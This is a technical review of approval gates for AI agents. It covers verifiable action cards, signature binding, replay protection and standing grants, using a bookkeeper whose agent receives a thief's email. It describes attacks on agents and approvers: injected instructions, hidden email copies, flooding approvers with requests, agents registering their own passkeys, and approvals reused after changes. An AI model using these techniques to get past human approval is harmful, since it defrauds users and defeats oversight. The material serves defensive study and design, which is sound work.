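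The largest known failure of this kind happened in February 2025, when thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Several people had to sign each transfer from the wallet, and they prepared and reviewed it on a web page run by Safe, which made the wallet software. Investigators hired by Bybit found that attackers had planted code in that page. The code showed the signers a routine transfer while they were actually signing an instruction that gave the attackers control of the wallet. Requiring several signatures didn't help, because all the signers relied on the same false display.

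### Consent Integrity

Weng's paper, from June 2026, applies the principle to agents and calls the result *Consent Integrity*. It has four conditions:

1. A trusted component computes what the approver sees from the action itself.
2. The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go and whether the action destroys anything, even if the agent has encoded the command to hide it.
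3. The agent can't interfere with the channel that carries the request and the answer.
4. Only the approved action executes.

The second condition is easy to meet for a payment call, which has named fields, but much harder for a coding agent's shell commands. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the file. No program can work out what every command will do, so Weng settles for a weaker guarantee. If the analyser can't classify an action, the approver sees it marked as uninspectable or high-risk, and never as safe.

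Weng built a prototype of about 500 lines that analyses commands, displays the results and checks that the approved command is the one that runs. Weng assumes the other protections. The prototype doesn't stop an agent from bypassing it, has no secure channel to the user, and has not run with a live agent.

The tests used two public collections of commands. GTFOBins is a catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, and Weng turned its entries into 1,330 commands. The prototype flagged 90.0% of them, naming a specific danger for 405 and marking the other 792 as uninspectable. It let the rest through without a prompt, and all of those used programs on its list of trusted tools.

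The second collection, tldr-pages, has 28,798 examples of normal use. The prototype marked 87.0% of them as uninspectable, nearly always because the program wasn't on the trusted list. Adding programs to the list would reduce these prompts but let more misuse through. Weng concludes that a mediator that only inspects commands at the boundary can't avoid this trade-off.

A company can avoid much of this problem by choosing the agent's tools carefully. If the bookkeeper's agent pays through a tool with four fixed fields, the gate can show her all four, but if it pays by running a script, the gate may have to show her a warning she can't interpret.

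### The Verifiable Action Card

Irshad and colleagues, who described their card in September 2026, built it into a working browser. Before the agent submits a form, trusted code reads the form's real destination and its field values, including hidden ones. On one test page, a button labelled "Save draft" sends 5,000 to a stranger's account. An ordinary prompt would describe the action as saving a draft, but the card shows a transfer with its recipient and amount.

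The card stopped every attack, whereas 72% of attacks succeeded with a prompt based on the button's label and 78% succeeded with no approval step. So asking for approval made little difference unless the request described the real action. The card didn't reduce interruptions much, since users would have seen 0.94 requests per legitimate task, compared with 1.00 for the label-based prompt.

In the tests, a program stood in for the user and refused anything the browser marked as elevated risk. The card's result therefore shows that the browser caught every attack, but not that a person would have noticed them.

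The company would also need to change the browser's rule for marking risk, which flags an outside recipient or an amount that the user's instruction doesn't mention. The bookkeeper asked the agent to pay Harrow's invoice without giving an amount or an account, so the rule would flag a payment to the account ending in 4417 as well as one to the account ending in 9082. A warning on every invoice wouldn't help her, so the gate should compare the account with the company's records instead.

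### What belongs on the card

Agent Step-Up, the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, has detailed rules for its card. Each rule blocks a particular way of misleading the approver:

- Trusted code fills in the card from the stored call and includes every argument. In simulations with an honest description, 20% of attacks got past a display that showed only the payee and amount, compared with 6% for the full card.
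- The title lists every recipient, account, web address and file that the call affects. Someone who receives a blind copy of an email counts as a recipient.
- Each value has a type and quotation marks where needed, so that a true/false setting looks different from the word "true".
- Invisible characters appear as visible markers, and the card shortens long values, with a control to expand them.
- Argument names chosen by the agent stay in a separate section, where they can't pass for trusted labels such as "Verified".
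- The card flags any command that contains a program to run.
- The agent's own explanation is folded away and marked as untrusted.

Two different calls, *Δ* and *Δ′*, must also never produce the same card, so *card(Δ) ≠ card(Δ′)*. The user prompts in the Model Context Protocol broke this rule in the study's tests. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through after the user accepted.

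Google's Agent Payments Protocol identifies each payee by a code, but its sample card displays a name that the merchant chose, so two payees can look the same. "The account ending in 9082" is also ambiguous because another account could end in the same four digits, so the card needs to show the full number.

With invented account numbers, the bookkeeper's card might look like this:

```
PAY 4,800.00 USD
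to account "602155389082"

CHECK BEFORE APPROVING
- The company has never paid this account.
- Account on file for Harrow Print: "602177144417"
- Source of the new number: email, not authenticated

EXACT CALL
Tool: pay
arg.payee:     "Harrow Print"    [text]
arg.account:   "602155389082"    [account]
arg.amount:    4800.00           [amount]
arg.currency:  "USD"             [currency]

YOUR REQUEST
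"pay the Harrow Print invoice that came in this week"

> Agent's explanation (UNTRUSTED, may be false)

[ REFUSE ]                          [ Approve ]
```

Harrow's name isn't in the title because the agent supplied the name and the bank sends the money to the account number. The gate generates the warnings from the company's payment history, its supplier records and the integrity label on the account number. The agent must not be able to change any of these.

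The card can't tell the bookkeeper who owns the new account, but its warnings give her good reason to phone Harrow before she decides.

### How much a truthful card helps

Kodathala and colleagues tested their card on the 609 AgentDojo pairs. In each pair, the agent requested the attacker's action but said it was doing what the user had asked. One simulated approver compared the display with what the task required, and another accepted the agent's text as true whenever the display included it.

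| Simulated approver | Agent's description | Card with the agent's explanation | Card without the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the display with the task | 54% | 3% | 3% |
| Believes the agent's text | 54% | 54% | 5% |

The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded. With the comparing approver, the only attacks that succeeded against the card were actions the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. But this approver knows exactly what the correct card should look like, so it does better than any person could. With the approver that believes the agent, the full card gave no protection until the researchers removed the explanation.

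They then gave the job to 15 language models from nine vendors. Each model saw the user's request and either the agent's description or the card, and had to approve or refuse. There were 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. In one attack, the user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to another address. All 15 models approved the email when shown the agent's description, which didn't mention the copy, and all 15 refused it when shown the card.

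Overall, the models caught 30% of attacks from the description and 98% from the card. Every model improved, and the worst caught 13% from the description and 90% from the card. The models did about as well with the explanation on the card as without it, unlike the simulated approver that believed the agent.

The attacks they missed most often on the card replaced a value with a plausible alternative, such as an account number with two digits swapped. They caught 88% of these. The new account for Harrow would be harder to catch, because the bookkeeper's request contains no account number to compare it with. A model would have to rely on the line showing the account on file.

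The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the card, and none when they saw the description. Most of these refusals were an artifact of the test. The researchers had filled message bodies with placeholder text to avoid using real content, and only the card displayed that text. The models gave the placeholder as the reason for 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%.

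The placeholders can't explain the high catch rate, which would still be 92% if every attack refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss. But a real card could cause similar trouble if it showed internal codes or unfinished text that the approver didn't expect.

### How closely people read

Nobody in these three projects tested a card on people, so we don't know how much of the improvement would carry over to the bookkeeper. The little evidence we have from people comes from ordinary approval prompts.

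Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work with Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as *approval fatigue*.

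Anthropic used the experiment to argue for replacing these prompts with an automated reviewer, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working in a test environment, and might have been more careful with their own files. But 13.6% is so low that extra care would have to raise it a great deal for these prompts to offer much protection.

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in real use. This figure is weaker evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe to approve. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to say no when the question seems worth considering.

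Developers report similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, so awareness alone doesn't seem to prevent it. The answers are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

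People do better in some settings. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action individually. Another group first chose whether to allow, forbid or be asked about each of four kinds of action. They chose to be asked in 114 of 140 cases.

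In the group that set rules, participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Each person set four rules, which implies that the group had 35 members. Each member faced seven excessive actions, or 245 in total, so about 60% went ahead. The group that approved actions individually blocked 20.1 percentage points more, so it let through roughly 40%.

These participants caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, perhaps partly because over a third of the actions in Yan's study were excessive, while the testers had to spot one bad command among many routine ones. The bookkeeper's situation is closer to the testers', because nearly all her suppliers' invoices are genuine.

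Approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Showing that effect could help with the second group, but only if users see few enough prompts to keep reading them.

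### When a model is the approver

Companies can also have a model answer the approval requests. In Claude Code's *auto mode*, the default on several paid plans since August 2026, a model reviews risky calls instead of the user. The model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the testers' experiment. If either the tester or the model could have stopped each command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, only six more than the model alone.

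Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a less favourable figure, with the reviewer missing 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The reviewer first applies a fast filter that blocks anything doubtful, then a slower check that reconsiders the blocked actions. The slower check cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary traffic, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

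In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be well above or below that. Weng also cites an independent test of auto mode that found a substantial miss rate, especially when the limits of the user's request were unclear.

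Anthropic commissioned a separate test of planted instructions, with 72 scenarios run ten times each. No attack succeeded against its newest models with auto mode on. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automated reviewer, let through 5.83% of attacks. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's models without their reviewer, so the test shows very little about how much that reviewer contributes. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

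Auto mode's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This keeps the agent from persuading the reviewer to make a bad decision, and keeps planted text out of the reviewer's input. But, as Anthropic acknowledges, the reviewer also can't tell where a value came from. For Harrow's invoice, it would see the bookkeeper's request and a matching payment, but not that the account number came from an email. A company that uses such a reviewer for payments should give it the same card the bookkeeper would see.

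Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. A first payment to a new account probably deserves the same treatment.

### Flooding the approver

An attacker who controls the agent can keep sending requests until the approver carelessly accepts one. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on repeated requests in any of the seven agent toolkits where they could measure this. In five of them, the agent could raise 20 requests in a single turn.

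Agent Step-Up allows one open request per session and three per user. It merges identical requests, accepts at most six calls a minute from a session, and locks out the agent after three refusals. In simulations where the agent could try up to 30 different harmful requests, the attack always succeeded without these limits and still succeeded between 45% and 60% of the time with them.

A simple calculation shows why the limits don't do more. Suppose the approver wrongly approves each harmful request with probability *m*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *k* requests gets through is

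*1 − (1 − m)^k*.

If the approver's miss rate, *m*, is 0.2, the chance that at least one harmful request gets through is over 99% for 30 requests and 49% for three, the most an agent can make before three refusals lock it out. The researchers assumed error rates about this high for some kinds of change, so a result near one half is to be expected. An approver who missed only 1% of harmful requests would let at least one of three through about 3% of the time. If the bookkeeper caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, that would happen more than 99% of the time.

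The limits therefore depend on an approver who reads the cards, and requiring approval for every action makes that less likely. Kodathala and colleagues also simulated an approver who becomes more likely to approve with every request in a ten-task session. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gate required approval for every action and in 62% when it required none. They succeeded in 31% when it required approval only for amounts and new payees, but mostly through actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking of the three policies changes with the assumed rate of fatigue, so these figures don't show how often a real gate should require approval.

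If the gate releases ordinary payments to accounts on file, the bookkeeper will mainly see cards for changed account numbers or unusually large amounts, and she will have time to check each one.

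## Signing the exact action when its data cannot be traced

The bookkeeper's approval card shows a warning that the account number ending in 9082 came from an unauthenticated email. The gate has no trusted source for the number, but it can still make the payment if she signs for it. Her signature replaces the missing provenance. Whether that protects the company depends on what she does before she signs and whether the agent can use her approval for a different payment.

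### When a signature can replace provenance

Provenance is evidence of where a value came from, and a signature is evidence that an authorised person accepted the value in a particular action. The gate can reasonably accept either as authority, because the thief can't produce either by writing an email. But a signature shows only that the bookkeeper agreed to the account number, and she may have no better evidence that it is correct than the agent had.

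A signature is therefore a good substitute only if she can check the number in a way the gate can't. If she has only the email and the card, the limit Fei and colleagues proved still applies, because a genuine notice and a good forgery would produce the same card.

A phone call to Harrow adds evidence that isn't in the text. Suppose Harrow's staff confirm a real change of bank 98% of the time and mistakenly confirm a false one 1% of the time. If the bookkeeper signs only after they confirm, her acceptance rates for genuine and forged notices are

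*p_L = 0.98* and *p_F = 0.01*.

The difference is 0.97, compared with at most 0.1 from the text alone in the earlier example. The call does better because, if she uses the old number, the answer depends on whether Harrow really moved banks.

Banks can supply a weaker check automatically. Payment providers in the euro area have had to offer a check of the payee's name on euro transfers since October 2025, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). This rule wouldn't cover Harrow's invoice, which is in dollars, and a thief with an account under a similar name might pass the check anyway.

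If the bookkeeper signs without checking, the company gets a valid signature on a payment to a thief. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for controlling what agents do, notes that an automated approver's signature likewise identifies who issued a permission but doesn't prove that the decision was sound.

Her signature also leaves the account number untrusted. It covers one payment and doesn't change the account on file, so she would get another card for next month's invoice. Promoting the number would spare her that card by making the number trusted for Harrow's later invoices, but a mistake would then cost the company more than one payment.

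### Dynamic linking in European payments

European banks already have to tie a customer's approval to a specific payment. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls this *dynamic linking*. When a customer authenticates a remote payment, the process produces a code, which might be a one-time password or a digital signature. The regulation sets these requirements:

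- The payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code must be specific to that amount and payee.
- Any change to either one must invalidate the code.
- The provider may accept the code only once.
- The provider must protect the amount, the payee and the information on the payer's screen throughout the process.

A payer can also approve a batch of payments with one code, which must be specific to the total amount and the listed payees.

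The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that the payer's own device doesn't have to compute the code. Passkey signatures are therefore one of several options, but they have the advantage that the bank can't produce them itself.

Dynamic linking stops a thief from using a code issued for one payment to authorise another. But if the thief persuades the payer to accept the wrong payee, the code will be valid for that payee. The bookkeeper faces this danger because the thief's email reaches the agent before she approves anything.

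The EU's planned replacement rules probably wouldn't get the company its money back. The Paypers reports that providers will have to refund unauthorised payments and payments that a fraudster obtains by impersonating the consumer's own provider. Harrow's bookkeeper would have authorised the payment, and the thief impersonates a supplier. The European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December 2026, and most of the rules wouldn't apply until late 2028 or 2029.

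A gate for agents has to link approvals to more than an amount and a payee. An email, for example, has recipients, hidden recipients, a body and attachments, and an attacker could change any of them. *Effect binding* ties an approval to one exact action, including all its details, so that nobody can use it for another.

### From a tool call to a signed payment

Suppose the bookkeeper phones Harrow, learns that it hasn't changed banks, and refuses the payment to 9082. The agent then proposes paying the account on file, which ends in 4417. Company policy requires her signature on any payment above 4,000 dollars, so she gets a new card. In Agent Step-Up, as Kodathala and colleagues describe it, the process works like this:

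1. The agent sends the call to the gateway, which rewrites it in one standard form, *Δ*. This *canonical form* includes every argument, the user, the session and an expiry time. The arguments might look like this:

```
{"account":"602177144417","amount":4800,"currency":"USD","payee":"Harrow Print"}
```

2. The gateway computes a hash of the form, called its *digest*: *h = SHA-256(JCS(Δ))*. JCS is a public standard that fixes the order of the fields, the spacing and the way numbers are written, so that the same data always gives the same hash.
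3. The gateway stores *Δ* and gives the agent only an identifier, *id*. It shows the card to the bookkeeper on her phone.
4. If she approves, the page asks her passkey to sign a challenge, *c = SHA-256(JCS({tag, h, id, n, g}))*. The tag identifies the type of message, and *n* is a random number that the gateway uses once. The last field, *g*, is empty unless she also allows similar actions in future.
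5. Her phone checks that she is the one using it, for example by fingerprint, and signs. The gateway verifies the signature with her public key.
6. The agent returns with the identifier. In one indivisible step, the gateway marks the approval as used, and then it executes the stored call.

If the thief's email makes the agent try again with 9082 after the bookkeeper has signed for 4417, the new account number changes *Δ* and therefore *h*. The gateway compares the digests, reports a mismatch and pays nobody. If the agent sends only the identifier, the gateway pays 4417, because that is the account in the stored call. The agent could request a separate approval for 9082, but the bookkeeper would get a card showing that number.

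The passkey needs no modification, because it already signs a challenge from the website at login. Agent Step-Up replaces the usual random challenge with a hash of the action. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for giving agents their own signing keys, uses passkeys similarly. The agent signs a statement of the action, which includes a flag recording whether a human approved it. If the flag is on, the agent must attach the human's passkey signature over a hash of the statement.

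Encoding the challenge as named fields prevents an attack in which one signature counts for two approvals. If the gateway joined the values together without field names, identifier 12 with random number 3 would give the same text as identifier 1 with random number 23.

The method adds little delay. On a laptop, Agent Step-Up took 3.5 milliseconds to handle a call that needed approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the signature, not counting network delay or the time the approver spends reading.

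### Getting the standard form right

A digest protects only what goes into it, so if the form leaves out a detail that matters, an attacker can change that detail without invalidating the approval. Agent Step-Up therefore refuses calls with unknown arguments. It also allows only one amount per call, because an attacker could otherwise add a second, negative amount to make the total look small.

The form can also be too sensitive to differences that don't matter. Two programs may write the same decimal number differently and get different digests. Kodathala and colleagues found this problem in Microsoft's action-bound approval design, where three of five sample numbers would have hashed differently in a verifier written in another programming language. Such a mismatch causes the payment to be refused, which is inconvenient but safe.

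General formatting rules aren't enough to tell whether two calls do the same thing, because judging which differences matter requires knowledge of the tool. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, tested this with 324 pairs of calls that had the same effect and 324 pairs that didn't. Rules written for each tool cut the share of equivalent pairs that the system failed to match from 13.9% to 0.9%, and in the test they never matched two different actions.

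Some calls refer to data that can change after the approval. If the agent asks to pay everything in `payments.csv`, a digest that covers only the file's name will still match after someone edits the list. A symbolic link, a file that points to another, has the same problem because an attacker can change where it points. The gate should include a hash or version number of the contents in the form, and resolve any links before it computes the digest.

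Time limits also matter because the facts behind an approval can go out of date even if the action doesn't change. Tsipursky's opinion piece *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock* suggests letting an approval for one narrow action last five minutes, and warns against carrying it over to later payments in the same login session. In his example, an employee approves a purchase just before the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a new delivery address. A scan of her face would still match even though the purchase had changed.

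### What binding prevents

Kodathala and colleagues tested four ways of abusing an approval after the user has given it. The attacker changed the arguments, reused the approval, applied a permission for similar actions to a new recipient, or redirected a symbolic link.

When the user approved only the session, all four attacks succeeded every time. With a one-time code, the attacks that changed the arguments or redirected a link still succeeded every time. None of the four succeeded against Agent Step-Up.

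These results follow almost directly from the designs, as the researchers acknowledge. An approval will work for any action unless it is correctly bound to a specific one. The tests are mainly useful as evidence that Agent Step-Up's code does what its design requires.

Their audit of ten toolkits is more informative. They could measure binding in eight of them. A toolkit passed if nobody could change the approved action, either when resuming the paused agent or by editing its saved state. It passed partially if it prevented changes by the person resuming the agent but not changes made by editing the saved state.

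| Result | Toolkits | How the action could change after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Pass (3) | OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's code approval, the Model Context Protocol's Python kit | No change succeeded |
| Partial (1) | Google ADK | Someone edits the stored session |
| Fail (4) | LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI, CrewAI's tool-call hook | Someone changes the saved arguments or message history, or a later piece of code changes the call |

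In five of the toolkits, restoring an earlier saved state made the agent execute an approved action twice. The approval had no expiry or one-time number of its own, so restoring the state also reset the approval to unused.

None of the toolkits produces an approval record that an outsider could verify. They store approvals as unsigned values, which anyone with access to the storage could alter. The researchers based this finding on reading each toolkit's interface, not on an experiment.

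An earlier paper, *Loopjacking*, had already reported one of the failures, in which attackers could replace an approved action in Agno versions up to 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues reproduced the attack in version 3.1.3, the newest they tested, although that version had stopped one simple form of reuse.

The audit covers only the toolkits' documented approval features, not protections that developers can add, and it leaves out Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. But a company that builds its payment agent on one of the four failing toolkits shouldn't assume that the built-in approval step covers the exact payment. The simplest fix is to keep the approved call in a separate gate and execute it from there.

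### Preview and commit

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) binds actions in a similar way but relies more on a policy than on a person's signature. In its example, an agent reads an invoice and emails it to an approver. The agent sees a short summary and a reference number, while the invoice stays in trusted storage.

When the agent proposes the email, trusted code writes out the full request, including the recipient, the user, the session and the version of the invoice. This is the *preview*. The code then computes a keyed digest,

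*h = HMAC(k, Canon(ρ))*,

where *ρ* is the request, *Canon* puts it in standard form and *k* is a secret key. HMAC is a common kind of message authentication code. A policy engine allows or denies that exact digest. To *commit* the action, a separate executor recomputes the digest and checks that the permission matches, is recent and hasn't been used. Only the executor can send email, so the agent can't go round it. For high-risk actions, the policy can also require the user's confirmation, tied to the same digest.

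Ma and Schmid prove a limit on what an attacker who controls the agent can do. The attacker wins if the executor accepts a request that the policy never allowed, or one that differs from the request the policy allowed, or the same permission twice. The probability of winning is at most

*P(forging an authentication code) + P(two requests sharing a digest)*.

Both probabilities are tiny with standard cryptography. The practical risk is that one of the proof's assumptions is false. For example, the standard form might omit a field that can change the effect, or an outside action might bypass the executor.

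In direct tests of the executor, SecureClaw blocked all 25 attacks and allowed all four legitimate requests. In a separate payment test, four attacks tried to raise a payment from 100 to 10,000 dollars, redirect it, forge its authorisation or repeat it. SecureClaw blocked all four, which had succeeded without it.

On AgentDojo, it cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.6%, while the share of benign tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. Exact binding can't make up for a policy that is too loose. In three of the four attacks that still succeeded, the policy either allowed the type of action but let the attacker choose the recipient, or lacked the context to rule the action out.

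The benchmarks also had no real users. A program confirmed every request that the policy allowed, so they tested the policy and the executor but not human approval.

Unlike a passkey signature, a keyed digest couldn't prove to the company's bank that the bookkeeper approved a payment, because anyone who could check the digest could also have created it.

### When the bank's reply gets lost

Using each approval only once is difficult because the gate cannot always determine whether an action happened. Suppose it submits the payment to 4417 and the bank completes it, but the connection fails before the bank's reply arrives. The agent receives an error and proposes the payment again.

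If the gate tracks only the one-time token it issued, it may create a new token from the same approval. Harrow then gets paid twice, even though each token is used only once. Xu and colleagues call this *semantic replay*.

To find out how readily agents repeat themselves, they gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions and made the outcome of each uncertain. Over 10,152 runs, the agents proposed an equivalent call again 39.8% of the time. The rate was highest when the confirmation went missing:

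| What went wrong | Share of runs in which the agent proposed the action again |
|---|---|
| Lost confirmation | 58.0% |
| Timeout | 46.0% |
| Ambiguous result | 31.0% |
| Delegation or restart | 24.0% |

Every run included a fault, so these figures don't measure how often agents repeat actions in ordinary work, but they show that a gate has to handle retries from agents that nobody has attacked.

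Xu and colleagues' solution, CapLease, keeps a permanent record for each combination of an action and a user's confirmation. The record also holds a budget, *b*, for how many times the action may happen. A single payment goes through these stages:

1. *Issued.* CapLease creates the record. If the agent asks again under the same confirmation, it gets the existing record and no new budget.
2. *Prepared.* Just before the call to the bank, CapLease reserves the payment and assigns it a fixed key. If several copies of the agent try at once, only one can make the reservation.
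3. *Committed.* The bank returns a receipt with the same key, and CapLease closes the record.

If the reply gets lost, the record stays at the prepared stage, and CapLease tries again with the same key. A bank that recognises the key returns the earlier result and doesn't pay again. Programmers call such a service *idempotent*.

The guarantee is a chain of inequalities:

*payments made ≤ payments started ≤ payments authorised ≤ b*.

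CapLease can enforce everything to the right of "payments made" by itself. The bank has to recognise repeated keys for the rest to hold.

Tests stopped and restarted the system 12,000 times, at 12 different points. No action happened twice when the receiving service was idempotent, but duplicates appeared when it wasn't. So if the company's bank doesn't support idempotency keys, someone should check the account statement before the gate tries again.

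Xu and colleagues also built a version that kept the same records on a server and gave the agent only a reference to them. It worked equally well, so the protection comes from the lasting record rather than the type of token. By contrast, SUDP, an earlier design, ties single-use approvals to exact operations. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it stopped the reuse of an old approval but allowed a new approval based on the same confirmation.

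Neither version would help if the bookkeeper approved the payment twice. CapLease treats a second confirmation as a second authorisation, and Agent Step-Up would treat a new request as a new call. Since the repeated payment has the right payee, account and amount, nothing on an ordinary card would give her a reason not to sign again. The gate should warn her that it has already sent an identical payment whose outcome is unknown.

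CapLease also depends on the original authorisation being sound. In tests that deliberately labelled outside content as having the user's authority, 94.1% of the security cases ended in an unsafe action. If a record authorises paying the thief 4,800 dollars, limiting it to one use still lets that payment through.

### What the formal proof assumes

Tests cover only the attacks that someone thought to try, so Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, the protocol-checking tool that found the enrolment attack, to examine Agent Step-Up's design over an unlimited number of sessions. In their model, a hostile agent chooses every call and explanation, and sees every signature and everything the gateway sends back.

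Tamarin proved that the user approved every action executed under an approval, that each approval leads to at most one execution, and that an outsider with only the user's public key can check which action her passkey signed. The first guarantee depends on three assumptions, including the one about enrolment. The researchers removed each assumption in turn, and Tamarin found an attack every time.

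| Assumption | Attack that becomes possible without it |
|---|---|
| The approver decides from the trusted fields on the card | The agent describes a payment of 500 to the attacker as "send 5 to alice", and the user believes it |
| Only the device's owner can register a user's first passkey | The agent registers its own passkey and approves its own calls |
| The approval page shows the action it asks the passkey to sign | The page shows one action and gets a signature on another |

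They also tested weaker designs to see which properties each part provides. Removing the step that marks an approval as used broke only the single-use guarantee. When a shared secret key replaced the passkey, the only property lost was an outsider's ability to verify who signed.

The proof covers the design, not the gateway's code, and assumes that the cryptography works. It can't establish that a real approver reads the card, so the evidence about inattentive approvers is directly relevant to whether its conclusion holds in practice.

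The honest-display assumption failed in the Bybit theft. If someone took over the bookkeeper's approval page in the same way, the gateway would correctly execute whatever payment her passkey had signed, and an auditor would find nothing wrong with the signature.

The same gap can appear in simpler systems. Tempo's *human authorization in agentic workflows*, the company's account of its own system, describes tying each approval to one change or deployment and requiring a fingerprint tap on the user's laptop. An agent can't make the tap, but malicious software could still change what the screen shows.

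The company should therefore keep other records besides the signature. Tsipursky recommends recording which agent made the request, what it had permission to do, who approved it, which version of the transaction that person saw, and what happened. For a changed bank account, the bookkeeper should also note the number she called and who answered, because her signature is not evidence that she made the call.

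## Approvals that outlast one action

The bookkeeper has signed for one payment to Harrow's account ending in 4417, and Harrow will send another invoice next month. If the gate needs her signature every time, an invoice that falls due while she is on holiday will go unpaid. She will also be signing for the same supplier and account every month, and the evidence on approval fatigue suggests that she will gradually stop reading the cards.

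A *standing grant* gives permission in advance for a bounded class of later actions. It spares the approver repeated requests, but it also removes her chance to notice a problem before each action, so the terms of the grant have to include the checks she would have made.

### What a standing grant has to fix

In Kodathala and colleagues' Agent Step-Up, a user can create a grant by ticking "allow similar" on an approval card. The gateway writes the grant from the call she is approving, so the agent can't choose the terms. Her passkey signs the grant together with the call. Every argument keeps its approved value unless the grant explicitly lets it vary. A grant can let an amount vary up to a cap, or free text vary up to a set length, but never a recipient, account, file path or web address. It also limits the number of uses and the total, and it expires.

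Suppose the bookkeeper signs a grant for Harrow with these terms:

```
action:       pay
payee:        "Harrow Print"
account:      "602177144417"
currency:     USD
max per use:  5000.00
max total:    12000.00
max uses:     4
expires:      after 120 days
```

The agent then proposes three more payments:

| Proposed payment | What the gate does | Total used |
|---|---|---|
| 4,650 dollars to 4417, for next month's invoice | Pays | 4,650 |
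| 4,650 dollars to 9082, after another email from the thief | Asks the bookkeeper, because the account is different | 4,650 |
| 4,650 dollars to 4417 again, after an email claims the invoice is overdue | Pays | 9,300 |

The third payment is a mistake, but it meets every term of the grant, which doesn't mention invoices. The company could require each payment to match an invoice listed as unpaid in records the agent can't edit. Even without that condition, the grant's limit on total payments restricts the damage. The following month's payment would bring the total to 13,950 dollars, which is over the limit, so the gate would refer it to the bookkeeper, who could then find the duplicate.

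With a cap of *c* per use, *n* uses and a total of *T*, the most that can leave the company under a grant is

*min(n × c, T) = min(4 × 5,000, 12,000) = 12,000 dollars.*

All of the money would go to Harrow, which would probably return an overpayment. If the grant had not specified which account to pay, the thief could have taken the same 12,000 dollars. The expiry date matters because the company might stop using Harrow and forget that the grant exists.

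Agent Step-Up's grants wouldn't suit a monthly invoice without changes. Each grant lasts for a single session, and a payment this large would exceed the gateway's default spending limit, so it would need a new approval even under a grant. The company would need grants that last across sessions and a higher spending limit for this supplier.

### What a careless approval costs

In one of Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, a hostile agent got approval to send something to one recipient and then tried to use the same approval for another. When the approver read the main fields of each card but sometimes missed a change, offering grants cut the attack's success rate from 0.20 to 0.00. When the approver often approved without reading, offering grants raised the rate from 0.30 to 0.70, since someone who carelessly approves a grant also approves everything the agent later does with it.

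These rates depend on assumed error rates, and each comes from only 20 trials, so 0.70 means 14 successes. The simulations also couldn't show whether grants reduce fatigue, because none of the AgentDojo tasks repeats a similar action. But the simulated risk is plausible and is a good reason not to offer a grant as a tick box on a routine payment card. A separate card could show the bookkeeper that she is about to allow up to 12,000 dollars over 120 days.

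### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

The company's gate can enforce its own grants, but a merchant or payment provider has no reason to trust them. A *mandate* is a signed standing grant that a third party can verify. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates for purchases by shopping agents. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses the word more broadly, covering both *open* mandates, which set limits on later purchases as a standing grant does, and *closed* mandates, which authorise a single purchase.

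There are two types of mandate, and each can be open or closed. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and the merchant verifies it. A payment mandate covers paying for it. The verifiers are the credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, and where relevant the card network and the merchant's payment processor. When the user is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The merchant signs a description of the final checkout.
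2. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, each containing a hash of that description.
3. A *trusted surface*, which must not contain a language model, shows both to the user and obtains her signature. In some setups, the company that provides the agent signs on her behalf.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and returns a payment credential.
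5. The agent gives the merchant the checkout mandate and the credential. The merchant confirms that the checkout is the one it signed, and its processor confirms that the credential covers that checkout.

When the user is absent, she signs earlier and the agent signs later:

| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| The user signs | Closed mandates for this purchase | Open mandates containing limits and the agent's public key |
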